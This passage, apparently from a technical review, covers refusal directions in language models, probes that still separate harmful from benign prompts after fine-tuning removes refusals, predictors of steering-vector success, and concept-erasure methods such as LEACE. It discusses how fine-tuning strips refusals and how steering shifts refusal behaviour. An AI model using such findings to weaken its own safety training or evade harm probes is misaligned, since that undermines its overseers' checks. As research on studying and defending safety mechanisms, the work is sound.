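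The smallest set offers a little more support, since only the highest-scoring model lost most of its refusals. But the other four models had nearly identical results despite their different scores. Testing models with much lower scores would have been the most informative. Three models in the ranking scored below Gemma, including Mistral-Nemo, but Lee and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of them.

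The link between the score's direction and refusal is also weak. When Lee and colleagues removed $v_\ell$ at one layer in each of six models, refusals clearly fell in only one, an older Mistral model. Removing some other direction had a clear effect in three more models. A direction that doesn't affect refusal could still indicate fragility, but researchers would need to test many more models to show that.

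### Separability after refusal is gone

A model can lose nearly all its refusals and still separate harmful from benign requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained probes on six aligned models and applied them unchanged to copies that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The researchers drew 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from one dataset, so that the source of a prompt couldn't reveal its label. Across four layers and three training runs per model, the original probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. In 67 of the 72 cases, the probe had a higher AUROC than a word-count classifier, which scored 0.834 to 0.846.

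These figures are somewhat inflated because the probes were tested on the same prompts they were trained on. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B with separate training and test prompts, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the word-count classifier. The signal was still detectable, but in the worst cases the probes did only slightly better than the word-count classifier.

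Much of the separability exists before a model learns to refuse. In the three base models the study tested, new probes had AUROCs only 0.026 to 0.043 lower than in the aligned versions. A probe that still works after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the effects of safety training have survived, because it would probably have worked without that training.

Accuracy at the old thresholds was much lower than the AUROCs, ranging from 50% to 95%. In 49 of the 72 cases it was no higher than 60%, where guessing would give 50%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* measured how far the average score had moved, in standard deviations of the original scores, and found lower accuracy where it had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). As with a probe applied to new kinds of requests, the scores of both classes can shift past a fixed threshold while their order stays much the same.

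In several cases, the fixed threshold flagged almost nothing, which means scores had moved towards the benign side. In the distilled models that Tsatsos tested, scores for hard benign prompts moved towards the harmful side and caused more false alarms. So a developer can't correct for retraining by always adjusting a threshold in the same direction.

Resetting a probe's threshold with new benign prompts can recover some of the accuracy lost in retraining. The researchers kept each probe's weights and moved its threshold to the 95th percentile of scores for 100 benign prompts. In the stricter Llama test, this recalibration raised average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on harmful and benign prompts) from 60% to 71%. The false-alarm rate on other benign prompts was 4% to 9%, compared with the intended 5%. Recalibration made some cases worse, and on a model fine-tuned on harmless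 data it lowered the probe's accuracy at all four layers.

If recognition survives, the damage to refusal probably lies in how later layers use it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found evidence of this after benign fine-tuning. The study decoded each layer's activations into scores for possible next words, then compared the scores of words that begin refusals with those of words that begin compliant answers. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. Swapping final-layer activations between models in different conditions showed that these activations controlled whether the model refused.

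## Predicting when steering will work

Adding a steering vector can change a model's behaviour strongly, do nothing, or have the opposite of the intended effect. Several studies have tried to predict the outcome from the activations used to build the vector. Most steer answers to multiple-choice questions, where the effect is easy to score, and few involve refusal.

### Contrastive activation addition and steerability

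The usual way to build a vector is contrastive activation addition (CAA), from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Suppose a question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and a researcher wants a vector for short-sightedness. The researcher runs the question twice, ending it once with the letter of the impatient answer and once with the letter of the patient one, and records the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over many such questions:

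$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\big),$$

where the plus marks the answer that shows the target behaviour. This is a difference of means, but both members of a pair share the same question, so the question's topic largely cancels out. An earlier technique used a single pair of prompts. Averaging over hundreds of pairs makes the vector less noisy.

To measure the effect, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, compared the model's scores for the two answers before it converts them to probabilities. The difference,

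$$m(x) = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-),$$

is the log of the odds between the answers. They added $\lambda v$ at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged $m$ over the test prompts at each strength, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. A slope of 1 means that raising $\lambda$ by one unit typically multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7.

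For small strengths, the slope is roughly $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the activation. The slope therefore depends on the length of $v$ as well as its direction. The studies below that use this slope don't rescale the vectors to a common length, so a dataset can seem hard to steer partly because its vector is short.

### Vectors that backfire on some prompts

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them about personality traits and attitudes, on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Steerability varied widely between prompts, and in several datasets almost half the prompts moved away from the target answer. The answer format explained part of this variation. Although the researchers randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, many vectors worked much better when the target answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets.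 Balancing the training data can keep the letter out of the average difference, but the model may still respond to the vector differently depending on the letter.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Steering vectors kept much of their effect when the researchers changed the system or user prompt. They transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved, which is a drawback because people usually steer towards behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

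Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training activations. They built vectors for 36 of these datasets in Llama 2 7B, each from 250 pairs, and tested each vector on 500 prompts. Steering moved about a third of all test prompts the wrong way, ranging from 3% in the most reliable dataset to 50% in the least reliable.

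They also tried seven formats for the training prompts, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. No format was clearly best. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 across formats, but a dataset that was easy to steer with one format was usually easy to steer with the others. As with refusal, quite different directions can produce similar changes in behaviour.

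### Agreement between pairs and separation along the vector

Braun and colleagues found that two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between $v$ and the individual differences $a_i^+ - a_i^-$. The second is d' between the positive and negative activations along $v$. Datasets with higher values of either had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way.

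Agreement was modest even in the best datasets. Writing $\Delta_i$ for the difference in pair $i$ and $\theta_i$ for its angle to $v$, the definition of $v$ as an average gives

$$\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \cos\theta_i}{\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is the average cosine, with longer differences counting more. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, individual differences were about twice as long as $v$ in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The average cosine was therefore about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even in a highly steerable dataset, a typical pair's difference points about 60° away from the steering vector.

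These ratios also show how much vector length could matter. When pairs disagree, their differences partly cancel and leave a short vector, so the same $\lambda$ gives the model a weaker push. This alone may explain some of the link between agreement and effect size. The share of prompts that move the wrong way is better evidence, because changing only the vector's length shouldn't usually change which way a prompt moves.

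The thesis interprets low agreement as a sign that a behaviour is too nonlinear for one vector to control. But a perfectly linear behaviour can also produce low agreement if the pairs differ in ways that don't affect the answer. Whatever the cause, at an average cosine of 0.5, only about a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference lies along $v$.

The results for prompt formats are a stronger reason for caution. Adding instructions made the pairs agree much more. With instructions and no answer letter, vectors from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets, but they didn't steer better. Presumably the pairs agreed because they all contained the same contrast between two instructions. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but a researcher can't make steering work simply by choosing prompts that raise it.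 (The test prompts had no instructions, which may have put these vectors at a disadvantage.)

Braun's thesis also measured separation along the Fisher discriminant and a logistic regression direction. Even in the less steerable datasets, the positive and negative activations hardly overlapped along either one. Cover's theorem made this inevitable, because the overlap was measured on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. The d' values along the Fisher discriminant did not correlate significantly with those along $v$, so the thesis's conclusion that separation along any projection predicts steering seems too strong.

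### Four measures on six models

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai compared four predictors of steerability: the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), directional agreement, manifold capacity, and the Two-NN intrinsic dimension of the pair differences. They tested these on 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They used half of each dataset to build CAA vectors and compute the predictors, and the other half to measure steerability.

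Each pair of dataset and layer is one observation. The table gives the range of Pearson correlations with steerability across the six models.

| Measure | All 38 datasets | 26 persona | 5 truthfulness | 7 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
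| manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.29 to −0.07 | 0.19 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.62 |

SNR and directional agreement predicted steerability best. Directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation than SNR in all six models, although Bhattarai and Alhanai describe SNR as the strongest predictor by both Pearson and rank correlation. Capacity did worse overall, despite being much harder to compute.

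Intrinsic dimension alone is a poor predictor of steerability because the relationship changes sign across behaviors. Datasets and layers with higher dimensions were easier to steer for safety and truthfulness but slightly harder to steer for personas.

#### Controls for layer and dataset

The middle layers have both high separation and high steerability, which alone could produce a correlation across all observations. To check, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated what remained. The correlation with steerability was still 0.74 for SNR, 0.68 for directional agreement and 0.60 for capacity, but it dropped to 0.07 for intrinsic dimension. The apparent relationship between intrinsic dimension and steerability therefore came mostly from differences between layers.

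Subtracting each dataset's average instead tests whether a measure can identify the best layer for a given dataset. SNR again had a Pearson correlation of 0.74, but its rank correlation was only 0.56. SNR is a useful guide for choosing a layer but wouldn't replace trying several.

The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For Llama-3.1-8B, the interval for the SNR correlation runs from 0.65 to 0.74, which suggests that the calculation treated each combination of dataset and layer as independent. But neighbouring layers have similar activations on the same dataset, and there are only 38 datasets. With 38 independent observations, a correlation of 0.69 would have an interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.83.

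Vector length may also inflate the results, since the squared length of $v$ is the numerator of SNR and a longer vector gives a steeper slope. On the persona datasets, the numerator alone correlated with steerability at 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the two Llama models, it had almost no correlation with steerability (−0.03 and 0.12), while SNR correlated at 0.70 and 0.65, so length can't be the whole explanation. Rescaling all vectors to the same length before steering would show how much length contributes.

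#### A test with a known direction

The true direction of a behaviour is unknown in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known target direction, $v_0$. Each activation was a sum of $v_0$ and 20 to 120 active background directions. Positive and negative examples differed only in their average amount of $v_0$. For each draw of 400 pairs, they computed the CAA vector and measured its cosine similarity with $v_0$.

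The rank correlation with this cosine was 0.91 for SNR, 0.90 for directional agreement, and only 0.43 for capacity. SNR was weakly related to the number of active background directions (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the directions overlapped. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that SNR predicts steerability because it measures how well the vector has recovered the true direction.

Some simple algebra predicts a strong correlation in this setting. With $n$ pairs, the estimated vector is the true gap plus sampling noise. The expected squared length of the noise is $T/n$, where $T$ is the total variance within the two classes. Since SNR is $\lVert v \rVert^2 / T$,

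$$\cos^2(v, v_0) \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n \cdot \mathrm{SNR}}.$$

With 400 pairs, an SNR of 0.005 gives a cosine of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.05 gives about 0.97. The experiment confirms that SNR tracks how well the true direction is recovered if a single such direction exists and sampling noise is the only obstacle.

Sampling noise doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in real models. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 200 to 500 pairs in the same format had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.99, yet many still failed to steer reliably. A precisely estimated vector can still point along something other than the behaviour, such as the form of the answer. The artificial data ruled this out because the classes differed only in $v_0$.

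Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their results are correlations and that separation may not cause good steering. They tested only CAA and only multiple-choice answers. They also did not check whether steering made free-form text less fluent, so the vectors that change answers the most may also reduce fluency the most.

#### A predictor based on the model's output weights

Two groups of activations can be separated even if later layers don't use the difference between them. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a measure closer to the output that requires no training. It takes the activations of an earlier layer, converts them into token scores with the matrix normally applied to the final activations, and measures how well the concept can be read from those scores.

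Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the measure's peak value had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering effectiveness. Its correlations for choosing a layer varied more, from 0.63 to 0.92. In two small models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the text, while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect. These correlations aren't directly comparable with those of Bhattarai and Alhanai, since the concepts and models differ. The approach might work for refusal, because refusal directions often promote particular opening words, but Billa's results on the 24 concept pairs don't show that it does.

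### Curvature as a predictor

If activations lie on a curved surface, moving them in a straight line may take them off it, into a region where activations don't normally fall. Linear steering would then work less well where the surface curves more.

#### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues developed an alternative to linear steering, called Curveball steering. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which is ordinary PCA after a nonlinear expansion of the data. The kernel

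$$k(x, y) = (x \cdot y + \gamma)^p, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } 3,$$

has the same effect as replacing each activation with all products of up to $p$ of its coordinates, without the need to compute them. A curve in the original space can become straight in the expanded one. Steering then takes three steps:

1. Convert the current activation into a small number of kernel PCA coordinates.
2. Move it by $\alpha$ along the line between the two class averages in those coordinates.
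3. Convert the result back approximately, and restore the part of the original activation that the coordinates could not represent.

The same $\alpha$ can therefore move different activations in different directions and by different distances. With $p = 1$, the method reduces to linear steering within ordinary PCA coordinates.

To test the effect of curvature, Raval and colleagues placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere embedded in 512 dimensions. They set the sphere's radius to $10/\kappa$ and varied $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 20. Linear steering and Curveball performed about equally below $\kappa = 2$. Above about 8, linear steering pushed points far from the sphere. Above 10, Curveball left points about a third as far from the surface as linear steering did. Curveball also moved points at least as close to the centre of the target class as linear steering did in 72.9% of the combinations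 of curvature and steering strength.

Part of this follows from the design. The range of steering strengths stayed the same while the sphere shrank, so high curvature also meant larger steps relative to the data. A step of 1.25 along the tangent of a sphere with radius 10 ends 0.08 from the surface, but on a sphere with radius 1.25 ($\kappa = 8$) it ends 0.52 away. The experiment shows that steps must be small compared with the radius, so the threshold of 8 can't be applied to a language model without measuring the model's radius of curvature and the step size in the same units. The distance measure also favours Curveball, because it averages distances to nearby training points, which Curveball uses to reconstruct its result.

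Raval and colleagues then steered two small language models. For the multiple-choice concepts, the table gives the largest rise in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points. For the four traits, it gives the rise in an automatic judge's score out of 100.

| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
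| power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In open-ended text, it won three, tied one and lost four, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement holds only for multiple choice. The linear multiple-choice results for Phi also look suspiciously low. Linear steering barely affected Phi's answers there but raised its trait scores by 61 to 90 points. Too small a range of steering strengths in the multiple-choice test could explain the difference.

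Raval and colleagues suggest a check that might predict which method will work better. For each concept, they correlate the length of Curveball's push on an activation with the distance from that activation to its paired example. For three of Llama's multiple-choice concepts, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54, and Curveball worked better on all three. For corrigibility it was −0.42, and linear steering worked better. It was close to zero for the four open-ended traits, and linear steering worked better on three of them. The pattern is promising, but they noticed it after seeing the results, and there are only eight concepts. The check also requires fitting Curveball first, which removes much of the benefit of a prediction.

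Curvature may not explain Curveball's gains. When the researchers grouped activations into clusters and built a separate linear vector for each cluster, these vectors differed considerably from the overall vector. A few linear vectors, each for a different kind of prompt, might therefore work as well as a curved path.

#### Steering along a curve of ordered concepts

The best evidence that curved paths matter comes from concepts with a natural order. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop. They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's, either along the loop or in a straight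 line.

The model's answer passed through the days in order when steering followed the loop. When it followed the straight line, probability jumped between days that weren't adjacent, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Months, letters and ages gave similar results.

To compare paths, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities. At each point on a steering path, they measured how far the output distribution $p$ was from the nearest distribution $q$ on that curve,

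$$d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

which is 0 when the two are identical. A path's energy is the average of this distance along it, so lower energy means more natural outputs. The table also shows how closely distances between activations matched distances along the output curve.

| Concept | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance |
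|---|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight paths had about 2.8 times as much energy on average as paths along the curve. Some advantage for the curve is unsurprising, because it passes through the average activations for the intermediate answers. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran a test in the opposite direction, searching for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs without requiring them to follow the fitted curve. The resulting paths were closer to the curve than straight lines were.

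Applying manifold steering to harmful requests isn't straightforward. With only two averages, one for harmful requests and one for benign, the smoothest curve between them is a straight line, so manifold steering would be the same as linear steering. A researcher would need intermediate points to get a curve, perhaps from requests graded by severity. Even then, the curved and straight paths would end at the same activation, so the choice between them would matter only for partial steering. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal among the abstract concepts that still need testing.

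*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers another explanation, attributing steering failures to directions in which the model's loss changes sharply as an activation moves. The paper uses "curvature" to describe the loss. A surface of activations could be flat and still contain such directions, so evidence for this kind of curvature wouldn't support a curved steering path.

### What carries over to refusal

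For most of the behaviours above, a larger effect counts as success. But a refusal vector should increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and steerability doesn't measure that.

If the log-odds of refusing are roughly linear in the activation, $f(x) = g \cdot x + b$, then adding $\alpha v$ changes them by $\alpha\,(g \cdot v)$ for every request. The requests keep the same order, and steering only moves the point at which the model starts to refuse. With a d' of 3 and a refusal threshold midway between the means, a push of one standard deviation raises refusals from 93% to 99.4% for harmful requests and from 6.7% to 31% for benign ones. A more steerable vector would reach the same trade-off at a lower strength but would not improve it.

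*PatchBench* (2026) tested unconditional refusal steering as a baseline and found that it produced high refusal rates on harmful prompts but noticeably worse performance on benign ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a similar trade-off for its 11 refusal directions. It measures how selective a direction is by the gap between the refusal rates on harmful and benign prompts at each steering strength. That gap would be a better target for prediction than how quickly either rate changes with strength.

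The amount of steering needed also varies between requests. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present. The level of refusal that a given $\alpha$ produces therefore depends on how close the model already was to refusing the request.

For refusal, the model seems to matter as well as the dataset. Son and colleagues added refusal directions to harmless or answerable prompts that their models normally accepted. Refusals rose greatly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and least in Gemma, although the directions came from the same sets of prompts. A prediction from the dataset alone would have missed these differences, though the choice of layers or the scale of the activations could explain some of them.

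The seven safety datasets that Bhattarai and Alhanai used come closest to the subject, but they test whether a model chooses a safe answer over an unsafe one. A vector that improves those choices might not affect whether the model refuses a request. Each pair in the datasets also shares a question and differs only in the answer, whereas refusal directions are usually computed from entirely different prompts. With AdvBench and Alpaca, a high SNR could come from differences in topic and style. Steering can also fail when two groups are easy to separate. A probe perfectly separated Sahoo and colleagues' reasoning tasks, but steering between them did no better than random shifts. A fairer test would compute SNR and directional agreement on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts matched as closely as Schwarz's, and check whether these measures predict the gap in refusals between the two.

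Better prediction can't remove the trade-off if every request gets the same steering. *AlphaSteer* (2025) makes the steering depend on the activation, with a constraint that keeps it close to zero for benign training prompts. In plots for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, malicious prompts moved towards refusal while benign ones barely moved. The plots show only two dimensions, and the constraint protects only activations that resemble the benign training set. Hard benign prompts are the most likely to lose this protection, because their activations can closely resemble those of harmful requests.

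## Removing the distinction and testing what remains

If harmful and benign activations differed only in their averages, shifting them until the averages matched would make the two classes indistinguishable. Researchers can test this by erasing the linear signal and training new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, on what remains. If these classifiers can still separate the classes, the classes must differ in more than their averages.

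This test can reveal differences in spread or shape even when a linear probe is so accurate that a nonlinear one could not improve on it, because after erasure a classifier can use only those differences.

### Equal means and linear guardedness

Activations *linearly guard* a label if no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction under any convex loss, such as logistic loss or squared error. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

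If harmful and benign activations have the same mean, no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant score. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which for a linear classifier is its score at the class mean. Giving every prompt the score at the shared mean therefore does at least as well as the classifier. If the means differ, a linear classifier with a small weight along the difference between them can achieve a lower logistic loss than any constant score.

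Two classes can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. Suppose two benign points lie on a line at −1 and +1, and two harmful ones at −3 and +3. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the label is linearly guarded, and no single threshold separates them. But squaring gives 1 for the benign points and 9 for the harmful ones, so a threshold of 5 separates them.

The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC, because neither is a convex loss. A threshold of 2 classifies three of these four points correctly, while a constant prediction gets two. The AUROC is 0.5 for these points, but it can be much higher for others. Suppose every benign score is 0, and harmful scores are +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. He, Li and colleagues (2026) also note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5 when the means are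 equal.

### The LEACE edit

LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Of all the linear edits (with an offset allowed) that equalise the class means, it changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. The general formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all activations, $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that correlate with the label. In words, LEACE centres and whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

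With two classes the formula simplifies. Let $v$ be the difference of means, without rescaling, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the activations. Then

$$r(x) = x - \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\; v.$$

The fraction is a rescaled Fisher discriminant score. Ordinary projection also subtracts a multiple of $v$, but the multiple is $v \cdot x / \lVert v \rVert^2$ instead of the fraction. Both edits equalise the means and differ only in how far they move each activation.

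For example, suppose $v$ points along the first of two coordinates, both coordinates average 0, and the first is typically half the second. Ordinary projection turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE turns it into (1, 2), because 1 is the best linear guess for the first coordinate given the second. Both edits leave only the information in the second coordinate, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could recover the same amount after either one. But (1, 2) is a more typical activation than (0, 2) for the language model to continue from.

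Erasing a concept can help a researcher test whether a model *uses* it. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer in turn and fits each edit to the output of the layers already edited. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An older method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24, presumably because it also damaged other information. For harmful requests, a researcher would scrub the harm label from every layer and measure how often the model still refused.

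### Kernel erasure

Researchers can extend linear erasure by adding nonlinear features and erasing those too. In the four-point example, they could add $x^2$ as a second coordinate and equalise its mean as well. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* with kernels, which stand in for a large set of nonlinear features, as in Curveball steering. One part of their algorithm searches for a direction to remove in the expanded space, while a classifier tries to predict the label from what is left. A small neural network then learns to make the corresponding change to the original vectors.

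They tested the method on GloVe word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, every classifier they tried, including a linear one, was more than 99% accurate. The table shows average accuracy after erasure; guessing would give about 50%.

| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel | Classifier with a different polynomial kernel | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
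| linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 98% | 97% |

The protection did not transfer to other nonlinear classifiers. Even changing the settings of the polynomial kernel was enough to recover the label. Ravfogel and colleagues also combined several kernels, but this didn't protect against the neural network either.

A variation on the earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the benign points are at $\pm\sqrt{5}$ and the harmful points are at ±1 and ±3. Both classes now have a mean of 0 for $x$ and a mean of 5 for $x^2$, so a classifier that is linear in these two features can't beat a constant. The classes are still perfectly distinguishable, since every benign point has $x^2 = 5$ and every harmful point has $x^2 = 1$ or $x^2 = 9$. The mean of $x^4$ also differs between the classes, at 25 for benign points and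 41 for harmful ones, so a linear classifier that included this feature could beat a constant.

The GloVe results also show that a flat boundary is compatible with a large nonlinear residue. Gender was almost perfectly linearly separable in these vectors, so a nonlinear probe could have gained almost nothing. Yet with the linear signal gone, a neural network could still recover nearly all of the labels. If harm behaves the same way, near-perfect linear separability says little about whether linear erasure would hide it. (Part of the failure may be specific to this method, which removes only one direction in the expanded space and makes the final change only approximately.)

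### Matching whole distributions

Another approach is to make the classes' entire distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for an orthogonal projection after which harmful and benign activations, or any other two classes, would be indistinguishable. They measure the remaining difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y),$$

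where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one class, $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the other, and $k$ is a kernel that measures similarity. If points are no more similar to their own class than to the other, the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, that happens only when the two distributions are identical.

The researcher chooses the rank $r$ of the projection, which is the number of dimensions it keeps. A higher rank preserves more of the other information in the activations but may leave more of the label detectable. Saillenfest and Lemberger say no single rank is best. They also offer a version that applies a form of LEACE first, because minimising an estimated MMD doesn't guarantee that the means match exactly.

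The rank could measure how complicated a distinction is. With two classes, LEACE always removes one dimension (if the means differ at all), so the size of its edit doesn't show how complicated the distinction is. Density matching has to remove every dimension in which the distributions differ, which in the four-point example is the only coordinate. For harm, a researcher could lower the rank until nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance on new prompts, and report the number of dimensions removed. That number would apply only to orthogonal projections, since another kind of edit might hide the label while changing the representations less.

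### How much information perfect erasure must destroy

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of the original information can survive if nothing about the label does. Let $X$ be an activation, $Y$ its label and $X'$ the edited activation. Perfect erasure means that the mutual information $I(X';Y)$ is zero, so that no classifier of any kind can do better than chance. The paper proves that in this case

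$$I(X'; X) \le H(X \mid Y),$$

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about the activation once the label is known. If a researcher insists on keeping $u$ bits, the edited activation must reveal at least $u - H(X \mid Y)$ bits about the label.

The four-point example reaches this limit. If the points are equally likely, identifying one takes two bits, and the harm label accounts for one of them, so an edit that completely erases the label can keep at most one bit. Replacing each point with its sign keeps exactly one bit, and the sign is unrelated to harm. Any edit that kept 1.5 bits would reveal at least half a bit about the label.

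The proof assumes a finite number of possible activations, each belonging to only one class. Under those assumptions, a label with two values accounts for at most one bit, a tiny part of the information in a 4,096-dimensional activation. Nonlinear erasure is therefore difficult because the right function is hard to find, not because of this bound. Finding the function was easy for four points on a line, but *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable method can protect a label against every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the activations could contain the label in encrypted form.

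### Differences that remain within subgroups

Even linear erasure can leave a linear difference between harmful and benign prompts within subgroups. Suppose a set of prompts is split evenly between computer security and cooking, and 80% of the security prompts are harmful but only 20% of the cooking prompts are. After erasure, harmful and benign prompts have the same average score along every direction. Suppose also that along one direction, security prompts still score 1 higher on average than cooking prompts with the same label. Because the harmful prompts are mostly about security, this topic gap raises their average by 0.6 relative to the benign prompts. For the overall averages to match, harmful prompts must score 0.6 lower than benign ones within each topic, assuming the difference is the same in both.

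He et al. prove a general version of this. Suppose two labels are associated. If an edit equalises the overall means for one label but preserves a linear signal of the other, the first label must remain linearly detectable within at least one subgroup. They studied embeddings, the vectors a vision model computes from an image. In their main case, the edit erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray embeddings that hospitals might share for detecting a collapsed lung. Most patients with tubes also had a collapsed lung.

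After LEACE, a linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new patients, the strongest classifier still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, its AUROC was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure, while logistic regression reached 0.606. The diagnosis therefore can't fully explain the classifier's performance, even though the diagnosis alone would give an overall AUROC of 0.886.

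He and colleagues also tested a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis, removing up to two directions instead of one. When they fitted both methods on the same embeddings used for testing, logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after ordinary LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the variant. Nonlinear classifiers still succeeded after either method.

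The pattern was stronger in photographs of faces, where the study covered 85 pairs of attributes and four vision models. After LEACE, the average AUROC on new images was 0.538 to 0.554 for linear classifiers and 0.863 to 0.903 for neural networks.

#### The error from a finite sample

The linear classifiers did slightly better than chance because LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues estimate the gap that remains in the wider population. In whitened coordinates, where each class has a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction, the squared distance between the means is roughly

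$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p\,(1-p)},$$

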